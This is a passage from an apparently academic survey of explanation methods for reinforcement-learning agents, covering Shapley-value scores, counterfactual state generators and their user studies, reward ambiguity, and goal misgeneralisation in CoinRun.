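On square 1, x contributes eight times as much as y to the choice of action but only twice as much to the return. Knowing y raises the probability of going east only from 1/7 to 1/3, but this reduces the average number of wasted moves from six to two. Both prediction scores are negative because square 1 is the furthest from the goal.

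On square 2, giving the agent only y makes it perform worse, because it can't rule out square 1 and is therefore more likely to go east, into a wall.

A high behaviour score can also hide how a feature affects the agent's other actions. In another gridworld in the 2023 paper, x contributed more than y to the probability of the best move, but the two contributed equally to the return because knowing x also made the worst move more likely.

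### Why SHAP on a value function doesn't explain outcomes

Before SVERL, researchers had applied SHAP to the value functions of agents that controlled power grids and traffic lights. Beechey and colleagues argued that these results, which the later paper would class as prediction scores, do not show which features helped the agent perform well, because the calculation never lets the agent act without the feature.

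They demonstrate this with a gridworld of four squares in which the best move is always north. Two squares have a value of 8, and the two nearer the goal have a value of 9. On one of the squares worth 8, the y coordinate gets a score of −0.5 because it reveals that the agent is in the row further from the goal. But the agent would go north even without knowing its coordinates and would still collect 8, so the outcome scores are 0 for both coordinates.

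Noughts and crosses shows the opposite error, where features that affect the outcome get no credit in the prediction scores. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every position has the same value and every prediction score is 0. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent loses unless it blocks the third square, and the outcome scores are highest for those two marks.

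The scores can have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue gets positive scores for behaviour and outcome because it narrows down the options. Its prediction score is negative because a clue of 0 would have left only BB, giving a better expected return.

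In 2023, Beechey and colleagues described scores for value functions as unrelated to an agent's performance or behaviour. The 2025 paper presents them as correct explanations of the agent's forecasts, which seems fairer, since an operator may well want to know why a forecast is low. The scores can also be informative about behaviour. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, the agent may re-roll either or both of two dice and tries to have a total of at least 10 when the game ends. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 scores −0.22 and the 6 scores 0.23. In every state of this game, a die had a negative score exactly when the best policy was to re-roll it. The paper doesn't establish how often this would happen in other environments.

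Applying SHAP directly to a policy causes a different problem if the actions are numbered. If north is 0, east is 1 and south is 2, an agent equally likely to go north or south has an average action of 1, which means east. SVERL avoids this by explaining the probability of each action separately.

### Interpreting the scores

The scores don't explain how a feature came to have its effect, and it is easy to find a convincing explanation even for scores assigned to the wrong feature. Beechey and colleagues, who designed the method, did this in 2023 with results for Taxi, a game in which a taxi fetches a passenger and takes them to a destination. They reported that the taxi's y coordinate contributed more to the return than its x coordinate, and explained that a taxi that didn't know y was more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a large penalty. In 2025, they disclosed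 that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, and that x contributed more. They say that their original discussion was not entirely wrong, but that it considered only some of the combinations of known features that go into a Shapley value.

Beechey and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses and testing them. In Minesweeper, for example, the outcome scores were negative for two unopened squares that contained mines. They suspected that seeing an unopened square made the agent more likely to open it. As they expected, the behaviour scores for opening those squares were positive. This supports the hypothesis, although both sets of scores rely on the same assumptions about unknown features. Changing the game and watching the agent would be a more independent test.

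Users can't get an overview of the agent's behaviour by averaging the scores over a long run, either. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's average behaviour score for any action is zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. The scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, so they cancel out. At the road signs, each cue scores 0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Averaging absolute values would prevent this, but would hide whether a feature made the action more or less likely.

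Outcome scores don't generally cancel out. The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides a feature in every state rather than just one. The local version restores the feature as soon as the agent reaches another state, so it can't show how mistakes build up when a sensor fails for a whole run.

### The cost, and a faster approximation

For an agent, the calculation for each subset of features may involve every state. With $n$ features and $|S|$ states, the computation needed for an exact explanation therefore grows as $2^n \times |S|$. The Minesweeper game has only 16 squares but about 175,000 states, so one explanation requires roughly 11 billion terms.

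Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores. Their method, FastSVERL, works in up to three stages:

1. A network receives states with some features masked and learns to predict the original policy's action probabilities. Many states look the same once they are masked, so its best answer is their average, which is exactly $\tilde\pi$.
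2. For outcomes, another network learns the expected return for each combination of a state and a set of known features. It learns in the same way as a deep Q-network, either from new runs or from stored ones.
3. A final network produces the scores of all features at once.

If $v_s(C)$ is the behaviour, outcome or prediction value when only the features in $C$ are known, the final network minimises

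$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v_s(C) - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

over many states and subsets. In other words, the scores of the known features should add up to the change that knowing them makes. With the right weights for subsets of different sizes, and a correction that makes the scores add up to the total change, the best solution is the Shapley values. Once the networks are trained, explaining another state takes almost no time.

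Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate exact values. Over 20 runs, the networks for all three stages reached a mean squared error below 0.01. This is a good result, but an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, so a behaviour score of 0.25 could come out as 0.15 or 0.35. Errors also carried over from one stage to the next, so a network trained on approximate values was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

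They then tried versions of the game with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Most of the networks converged within about a million updates, and the number hardly grew with the size of the game. This shows that the method is computationally feasible at that scale, but not that it is accurate, because nobody can calculate the exact scores for comparison. The final network may simply have learned to explain the errors of the earlier ones.

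The evidence is weakest for outcomes. Beechey and Şimşek have no proof that the network for expected returns converges, and the final network's remaining loss rose from 0.16 in the smallest of these games to 0.76 in the largest. These losses don't directly measure the error in the scores, but they give no reason to think the scores are accurate.

For behaviour scores, it may help to skip training the first network and instead draw one random state that matches the known features at each training step. In the small Mastermind game, this halved total training time and was as accurate as using exact values.

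FastSVERL can also run while the agent is still learning, which matters because scores for an old policy may be wrong for the new one. The explanation networks' error rose sharply as the agent improved when they received only one or two updates per agent update, but stayed relatively low with 10 or 50. Beechey and Şimşek did not test whether these scores help people understand agents better, and they call for user studies.

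### SVERL and the four questions

SVERL is more precise than saliency maps about which features mattered, because users know which quantity its scores divide up. For instance, they can learn that the first road sign mattered for the turn but not for the return.

The scores don't show what change to the state would lead to a different action. For example, the outcome score of 4 for x on square 1 compares an agent that sees its x coordinate with one that doesn't, so it doesn't show what the agent would do if x had a different value.

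Comparing scores across states can give some idea of what the agent will do next. While the taxi is on its way to the passenger, the passenger's location has by far the highest behaviour score and the destination has a slightly negative one. Once the passenger is on board, both score highly. A person who knows the game will recognise a plan to fetch and then deliver the passenger, but has to choose the two states and put them in order, because each set of scores covers only one state.

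Outcome scores come closest to the agent's goal because they depend on the rewards. However, they summarise the whole future in a single number, the expected return, so different events can produce the same scores. Suppose the car in the road-sign example received a penalty of 10 for leaving the map instead of a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. Every return would fall by 10, but the scores would stay the same because they measure only differences between returns.

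The car's goal would nevertheless have changed from reaching a destination to staying on the map. If it could also end the trip by parking at the first junction, for a reward of −1, the best policy under the old rewards would still be to drive on, for a return of 8. Under the new rewards, driving on would give −2 and parking −1, so the best policy would be to park. A user could not have predicted this difference from the original scores.

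The explanation also omits the order of events. The return of 8 at the first junction comes from a reward of −1 followed by a reward of 9, but the reverse order would give the same total. To distinguish the two orders, an explanation would have to split the expected return by time step.

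## Counterfactual states for a policy

A counterfactual state $s'$ differs as little as possible from the present state $s$, but in it the agent takes another action, $a'$, instead of $a$. It therefore shows what change to the state would lead to a different action, which Shapley values don't show. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Space Invaders, a game in which a ship shoots at descending aliens. The agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one alien were removed from the screen.

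Searching over pixels for a counterfactual fails for policies much as it does for photographs. When Olson and colleagues tried an existing pixel-search method on Atari screens, it returned either the original screen or one full of snow-like specks, so they trained a network to generate counterfactual screens instead.

### Searching inside the agent's network

The method starts by cutting the agent's network in two. The first part, $A$, turns the screen into 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$. The second part, $\pi$, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. Several further networks then learn from recordings of the agent's play:

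1. An encoder $E$ compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A generator $G$ redraws the screen from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
2. A discriminator tries to guess the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the encoder learns to make it fail. Otherwise the generator could redraw the screen from the 16 numbers alone and ignore the probabilities. Now it has to get whatever goes with the choice of action from the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.
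3. A second encoder and decoder, $E_W$ and $D_W$, translate $z$ into a smoother space of 128 numbers and back. An ordinary space of this kind has gaps, and a point in a gap gives an unrealistic screen.

To explain a decision, the program takes an alternative action $a'$ and looks for the point

$$z_W^* = \arg\min_{z_W}\ \bigl\lVert z_W - E_W(A(s)) \bigr\rVert^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_W), a')\bigr)$$

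The first term keeps the point close to the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. The program converts the result into action probabilities, and the generator draws the counterfactual screen from these probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

"Close" means close in the agent's internal representation, which need not match what a viewer would call a small change. The formula's second term also keeps falling as $a'$ becomes more probable, even after $a'$ is the most likely action. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers that term by 3.9, which can offset a good deal of extra distance. The method also never runs the agent on the finished picture to check that it would take $a'$.

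Some of the generated screens were plainly wrong. One for Seaquest contained two submarines, although no screen in the training data did. In a first study, 30 people who were not machine-learning experts rated Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, generated screens 4.00, and screens from a simplified version of the method 1.93.

### Whether people could spot a flawed agent

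In the second study, Olson and colleagues tested whether the pictures were useful. They trained one normal Space Invaders agent and one that could not see its own ship. Both scored about the same, and the flaw was hard to spot by watching them play.

Sixty people played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one had a malfunction. They then looked at 20 screens, ten per agent, each with a counterfactual and a picture highlighting the differences, and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a summary of their ticks, they again named the faulty agent. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactuals. For the other half, each counterfactual was the nearest real screen, from 25 million recorded frames, on which the agent had acted differently.

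| Counterfactuals shown | Right agent, before | Right agent, after | Right flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
| Nearest recorded screens | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

Nobody had been able to name the flaw from the videos. The paper states at one point that both kinds of counterfactual helped significantly, but its table and discussion show that the recorded screens did not. The drop from 19 to 14 could easily be chance. Participants found the recorded screens confusing, and many of these screens were very different from the original, with whole groups of aliens added or missing.

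In the counterfactuals generated for the flawed agent, the ship never moved. A viewer who noticed this across ten examples could work out that the agent was blind to the ship. This makes the method a good test for blind spots, although the researchers chose a training setting for the flawed agent that made the changes more visible.

### Translating a state from one action to another

People can find a blind spot just by noticing which object never changes. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) wanted counterfactuals that also help people understand an agent's strategy. Their example is a Pac-Man agent that doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the route. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

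They treat the problem as image translation, for which researchers already had networks that turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra and leave the background alone. Here each action defines a group of states, or *domain*:

$$A_i = \{\, s : \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

A counterfactual for "right" is then a translation of the current screen into the domain of screens on which the agent goes right. The generator $G(s, a')$ learns from three requirements. A discriminator should not be able to tell its screens from real ones. The discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a screen, should predict $a'$. And translating the result back should restore the original screen, so the training minimises

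$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \bigr\rVert_1$$

which discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

The method needs only recorded screens and actions, so it works for any type of agent. But the generator learns from the discriminator's imitation of the agent, not from the agent itself. The recordings also need preparation. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random a fifth of the time to reach more varied states, left out the states where it had done so, removed duplicates and balanced the number of screens per action. When they skipped this preparation for one agent, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 59% to 45%.

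The table shows how often the agent really took the stated action when it received the picture:

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, normal score | 59% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 53% | 17% |

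The two Space Invaders agents are the ones Olson and colleagues trained. So 90% of their participants identified the flawed agent with the help of a method that, by this measure, generates pictures most of which do not produce the intended action. People can evidently do well at a task even when individual explanations are false, as long as the errors preserve the relevant pattern.

#### The Pac-Man study

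Huber and colleagues then tested whether people could tell the three Ms. Pac-Man agents' strategies apart. They recruited 90 people online and kept 81. For each agent, participants saw five screens with the action it took, and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point for that agent if they chose the object its rewards emphasised and no wrong one. Out of three points, people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80, those who saw Olson and colleagues' averaged 1.18, and those who saw GANterfactual-RL's averaged 1.65.

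The GANterfactual-RL group's lead over both other groups was statistically significant, but the groups may not be fully comparable. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and nobody in the group without counterfactuals. One reason for excluding people was that they never looked at the counterfactuals, and this could not apply to the group that had none. The 23 people who remained may therefore have been more attentive.

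In another task, participants chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive. Neither type of counterfactual helped. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but one that takes risks to eat blue ghosts can earn more points. The counterfactuals did not make participants more satisfied either, and some participants complained of visual errors in the images.

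### Four frames instead of one

The Atari agents receive the last four frames as input, which lets them detect motion. GANterfactual-RL generates only one frame, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times for the validity test. The agent therefore received four identical frames, in which no ghost or bullet moved. If it changed its action, the cause could have been either the altered object or the lack of motion.

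Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, make this criticism and generate all four frames. They also object that the earlier generators have no guidance about where to make changes. (Their further complaint that users of Olson and colleagues' method cannot specify the alternative action seems mistaken, since its objective takes $a'$ as given.) SAFE-RL gives the generator a saliency map $m$ of the original state, with values between 0 and 1, and adds a penalty for changing pixels that are not salient:

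$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \bigr\rVert_1$$

One term penalises changing a pixel with a saliency of 0.1 nine times as heavily as making the same change to a pixel with a saliency of 0.9. Another term uses the agent itself, rather than an imitation of it, to judge whether the new frames lead to $a'$. In one example, an agent driving on a motorway accelerates, and the user asks when it would slow down instead. SAFE-RL generates an image of the car surrounded by other vehicles.

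Samadi and colleagues compared it with the two earlier methods for three types of agent in five environments, two of them driving simulations, and report better validity and smaller changes. The penalty may still misdirect the generator, because the pixels that influence the present action are not always the ones that could change it. An empty stretch of road may have low saliency even though a car there would make the agent brake. The generator can still put a car on the empty road, because the penalty is only one of several terms, but this incurs a larger penalty than changing a vehicle that is already highlighted.

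### States that look close and are not

All three methods measure closeness by comparing features, pixels or internal representations. This measure is a rough guide to how hard a change would be for a loan application, but it can be badly wrong in an environment with a transition function.

Suppose an agent has to balance a pendulum upright with a motor, and the state features are the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle and its speed. At about 37 degrees from upright, the cosine is 0.8 and the sine is 0.6. A search designed to change few features might lower only the cosine, to 0.5. But the squares of an angle's cosine and sine always add up to 1, and these add up to 0.61, so no pendulum can be in this state. The policy will still return an action for these numbers, but a user would learn nothing from it about a real pendulum.

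A possible state can also take many actions to reach. Suppose the motor can hold the pendulum still only within 24 degrees of upright. From rest at 20 degrees, the agent can push the pendulum up directly. From rest at 30 degrees, it has to let the pendulum fall and build up a swing. The agent therefore needs many actions to get from one state to the other, although they are only ten degrees apart.

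Gajcin and Dusparic give a similar example from chess. They used a counterfactual method designed for classifiers to find a position in which a particular move would be best. The method returned a position that differed little from the original, but no sequence of legal moves led from the original to it. They conclude that such a counterfactual is useless as advice. If someone asks why an agent in the strategy game StarCraft doesn't attack, a useful answer might be that it must first build an army.

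Whether a counterfactual state must be reachable depends on what the explanation is for. In the Pac-Man example, removing the ghost is informative because it isolates one possible cause, even though the ghost cannot vanish in the game. Olson and colleagues' participants found the flaw without knowing whether the game could get from one screen to the other. A state that cannot be reached from the current one can still help with diagnosis, provided the environment could be in it. But someone who wants to bring about the other action needs a path to the counterfactual state.

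### RACCER: searching by playing

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for the path directly. Their program starts from the present state $s$, tries sequences of actions and looks for one after which the agent would choose $a'$. It replaces feature distance with three costs for a sequence $\mathbf{a}$:

- *Reachability*, $R$, is the number of actions in the sequence.
- *Fidelity*, $F$, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would itself choose these actions. For an agent that nearly always picks up the blue key, a counterfactual in which it holds the red one may be correct but unrepresentative.
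- *Stochastic uncertainty*, $S$, is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose $a'$ at the end, given that chance events can change the state on the way.

The program looks for the sequence with the lowest weighted sum

$$L(s, \mathbf{a}, a') = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

It builds a tree with $s$ at the root. In each of 300 rounds, it picks a promising state, tries every action there and scores the resulting states. To estimate $S$, it replays the sequence ten times and counts how often the agent then chooses $a'$. Finally, it discards all states in which the agent would not take $a'$ and returns the best remaining state.

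Fidelity also penalises longer action sequences. If the agent would choose each action with probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.27 for three actions and 0.65 for ten. The ideal counterfactual under this formula is a state the agent is about to enter anyway, such as "it isn't shooting yet, but it will after moving up one step". The user can learn something about the agent's next moves from this, which the image methods aren't designed to show.

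#### Results in two small games

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on two gridworlds. In the first, an agent on a five-by-five grid has to line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls in the middle column can block the shot and grow back. The second is Frozen Lake, where moves on ice sometimes fail.

| Measure | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon: RACCER | Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Lake: RACCER |
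|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual found | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Possible under the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent takes the stated action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability cost (0 to 1) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity cost | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Stochastic uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Much of RACCER's lead follows from its design. Its states are always possible because it reaches them by playing, and always valid because it discards invalid ones. GANterfactual-RL was also built for images, not for boards like these. Its reachability cost is more informative about the states it generates. A state received the worst cost of 1 if a search up to 20 actions ahead didn't find it, so an average of 0.98 means that almost none were found. RACCER's fidelity cost of 0.79 is not very good either, since it means that, by RACCER's own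 estimate, the agent would follow the chosen path only about one time in five.

RACCER found no counterfactual in 123 of 500 cases in the dragon game. In 80 of these, the trained agent would never have taken the requested action. For example, it has no reason to go left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. A user might reasonably ask why the agent never goes left, but a search restricted to states that can follow the current one cannot find a counterfactual that answers the question.

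The researchers also ran a user study in the dragon game and kept the answers of 121 people. Participants studied ten states with counterfactuals for each of two agents, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states. They were right 76.19% of the time with RACCER and 70.94% with GANterfactual-RL. The difference is statistically significant and amounts to about one more correct answer in 20. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it didn't measure how much either method helped compared with having none.

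One of the two agents avoided the high cost of chopping down walls, while the other favoured finishing quickly. When people were asked which agent to choose for low cost or for speed, 53.17% answered correctly with RACCER and 58.62% with GANterfactual-RL. The difference was not significant, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Predicting more actions correctly did not enable people to recognise the agents' preferences.

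#### A larger system

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested the same approach on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations and 38 state features. The agent chooses two stations and how many bikes to move from one to the other. Of the states generated by GANterfactual-RL, 82% satisfied basic rules, such as not storing more bikes than a station can hold, compared with 100% of those generated by RACCER.

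GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training but then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond. RACCER needed no training but took 191 seconds per counterfactual, or 35 seconds with an evolutionary algorithm in place of the tree. Both methods succeeded for 99% of the states, but the test counted any change of action as a success, presumably even a difference of one bike. RACCER also needs a simulator that it can reset to any state, and this is easy to arrange for a game but not for a city.

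### What could have been different, besides the state

RACCER changes the meaning of "close", but it still explains one action by pointing to another state. In their earlier review, Gajcin and Dusparic proposed widening the definition of a counterfactual explanation. Their example is an autonomous taxi that takes a longer route with a passenger on board, who may think the car is lost or cheating. A counterfactual state could correctly show that the taxi would have gone straight on if the destination had been two streets further north, but this would do little to reassure the passenger. The better explanation is that the taxi is on its way to collect another passenger, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver this one.

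They distinguish five things that a counterfactual could change. All five can be illustrated with the taxi:

| What changes | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Features | With the destination further north, it would have gone straight on |
| Goal | If it had been delivering this passenger first, it would have taken the short route |
| Objective | If it had put speed before safety, it would have taken the motorway |
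| Event | If the short route had not been blocked, it would have used it |
| Expectation | If the law allowed taxis in the bus lane, it would have used the lane |

Each of these changes could explain a single action, a plan (a sequence of actions such as a route) or a whole policy, which makes 15 combinations. The choice between action, plan and policy matters most when single actions are small. For example, passengers are more likely to ask about a car's route than about why its steering wheel turned by two degrees.

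The categories in the table overlap. The roadblock is a state feature if the taxi's cameras can see it. The goal is also a state feature if the policy receives the current task as an input, and an ordinary method can then change that input to test how the taxi responds. A preference that comes from the training rewards, as in the gridworld with the ice, is not part of the state. Finding out what a different preference would have led to therefore usually requires training another agent, which may differ from the first for unrelated reasons, such as the random seed.

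Using a change in state features to explain a change in policy is also odd, because a policy already specifies what to do in every state. A different state can lead to a different policy only if the agent switches between several policies or is still learning.

GANterfactual-RL, SAFE-RL, RACCER and Olson and colleagues' method all explain an action by a change of features, so they belong in the same cell of the table. The 2026 bike-sharing software also explains single actions. One of its variants, RACCER-Rewind, changes the agent's earlier actions to find what would have led the agent to act differently now, and past actions are not among the five categories.

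Some methods come close to explaining a policy by a change of objective. Gajcin and Dusparic describe one that compares an agent's policy with alternatives that balance objectives such as travel time and energy use differently. It reports how much the agent could gain on one objective and how much it would lose on the other. From this, the taxi's passenger could learn that a faster policy exists and how much more energy it would use, but not how much more weight the taxi would have to give speed before it chose that policy.

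## Why explanations of single actions leave goals and the order of events open

A reader may misjudge where an agent is going even when the counterfactual state they are shown is valid, realistic and reachable. Most explanations of a single action leave out the environment's responses, the rewards and anything the agent observed earlier. A corridor of five cells can illustrate the consequences of these omissions, and also where the argument is weaker than it seems.

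### Two policies in a corridor

An agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent is in cell 2, 3 or 4, and a coin lies in cell 1 or 5. These two positions are the state features. Policy A moves toward the coin, and policy B always moves right. When the agent is in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 5, both policies move right, and a user asks why.

The Shapley values for "right" depend on the reference distribution. If the coin is in cell 5 in every reference state, both policies always go right, so the probability of "right" is 1 whichever features are known, and every score is 0. If the coin is instead equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 5, wherever the agent is, policy A goes right with probability 0.5 when the coin's position is unknown and 1 when it is known. The coin's position therefore scores 0.5 and the agent's position scores 0. Under policy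 B, all scores are still 0.

| | Policy A (to the coin) | Policy B (always right) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin's score, coin always in cell 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin's score, coin in cell 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Action if the coin moves to cell 1 | Left | Right |

The zeros in the top row are correct, but they don't help the user tell the policies apart. A counterfactual helps more, because moving the coin to cell 1 makes policy A go left, while no change to the state makes policy B go left. However, many methods accept only counterfactuals that resemble recorded states. If the coin were in cell 5 in every recorded state, such a method would find no counterfactual for either policy.

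### The environment is missing from the calculation

With a fixed reference distribution, Shapley values depend only on the policy's outputs, not on the transition function. Suppose a second corridor has a trapdoor, so that moving right from cell 4 drops the agent back into cell 2. With the coin in cell 5, policy A takes an agent from cell 2 to the coin in three moves in the ordinary corridor, but sends it round cells 2, 3 and 4 for ever in the corridor with the trapdoor. The coin's Shapley value is 0.5 in both corridors, and moving the coin to cell 1 reverses the action in both. A counterfactual method that measures closeness by features also ignores the transition function, whereas RACCER takes it into account by searching for counterfactuals through actions in the environment.

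Explanations of single actions can also leave out the order of events. Policy C fetches the coin from cell 5 and carries it back to cell 1. It needs one more state feature, which records whether the coin has been taken. The agent goes right if the coin has not been taken and left if it has. For an agent in cell 3 that has not yet reached the coin, a counterfactual explanation could be "had the coin been taken, I would go left".

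The counterfactual is true, but it doesn't imply that the agent will take the coin itself. In the ordinary corridor, the agent moves right twice, picks up the coin and moves left four times. In a corridor where only a second player can pick up coins, it goes to cell 5 and waits. The policy and the counterfactual are the same in both corridors. Whether the agent will go left after reaching the coin depends on what happens when it steps on it, which the transition function determines.

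### Many rewards fit one policy

Inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that there is usually a large set of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem. If $R$ lists the reward for each state, then policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

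$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \geq\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of transition probabilities, one for following the policy and one for always taking action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of every state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

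A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test. Any reward function that passes will still pass if it is multiplied by a positive number or if the same constant is added to the reward in every state. Amin and Singh consider these two changes superficial because they never change which policy is best in any environment.

Other differences do change it. Suppose the coin stays in cell 5, the agent collects a reward at each step for the cell it is in, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, all three reward functions below make "always go right" the best policy. The last column shows what would be best if there were a wall between cells 4 and 5.

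| Rewards for cells 1 to 5 | Best policy | Best policy with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Right | Anything |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | Right | Right, to stay in cell 4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 2 | Right | Left, to stay in cell 1 |

A user who knew the complete policy for the open corridor could not tell which of these rewards had produced it, and an explanation computed from the policy would not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the rewards as the object itself. This rule covers counterfactual states, Shapley values for actions, and even a decision tree that reproduces the policy exactly.

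The ambiguity remains even if we record whole runs in the same environment, so it isn't specific to explanations of single actions. Skalse and colleagues show that the trajectories of an optimal policy are slightly more ambiguous than the policy itself, because they include its actions only in the states it visits.

An agent's action values provide more information. If they are exact and the user knows the transition function and the discount factor, the user can calculate the expected reward for each action by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state. However, a deep Q-network only estimates action values, and its estimates may be poor in states it rarely encountered in training. If the agent chooses better actions more often according to a known formula, the user can also calculate from its action probabilities how much better one action is than another, but a trained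 policy may not follow such a formula.

Rewards inferred in one environment may also be useless in another. In the ordinary corridor, the agent never drops from cell 4 to cell 2, so a reward of −100 for the drop fits its behaviour as well as one of +100. With the trapdoor, the best policy depends on that reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, then even knowing the exact action values does not constrain the rewards in a new environment wherever its transitions differ from the old ones. This ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the present state and action, but the ambiguity in the table remains.

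### What the agent observed earlier

All the policies so far respond only to the present state. A policy with memory also uses a summary $m_t$ of earlier observations:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = u(m_t, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the present observation and $u$ is the rule that updates the memory. Suppose a lamp in the corridor lights up green or red for one step before the agent may move, and then goes dark. After green the agent goes right, and after red it goes left. When the user asks why it went right from cell 3, its present observation consists of its position and a dark lamp, which would have been the same after a red light.

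If the explanation method keeps the memory fixed, and the lamp is dark in all its reference states, the present features score 0. If it treats the memory as one more feature that can be unknown, the memory scores 0.5. That score is correct, but the memory may be several hundred unlabelled numbers, so the user would learn only that something in the past mattered.

This gap is the easiest to close. A method can treat every past observation as a feature, which gives the green lamp a score of 0.5 and allows the counterfactual "had the lamp been red". However, the method then explains the action by the agent's history instead of its present state. The number of features also grows with each step, so two features over 100 steps become 200.

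### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues' edits to a CoinRun agent could not show whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated these two goals in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents without memory for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level. The coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right and going to the coin earned the same reward.

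In the test levels, the coin lay in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dealt with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the goal its rewards were meant to teach.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a policy that picked at random from three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's rate is little evidence that it was even partly aiming for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. This is plausible, although their further evidence consists of individual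 levels, such as one where the agent jumps forever against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

#### What the attribution maps left open

Langosco and colleagues also made saliency maps from the gradient of the critic's value estimate. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level, and occasionally the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the maps alone could not rule out that the coin had some influence.

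Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's average estimate was much higher near the end, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's map would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

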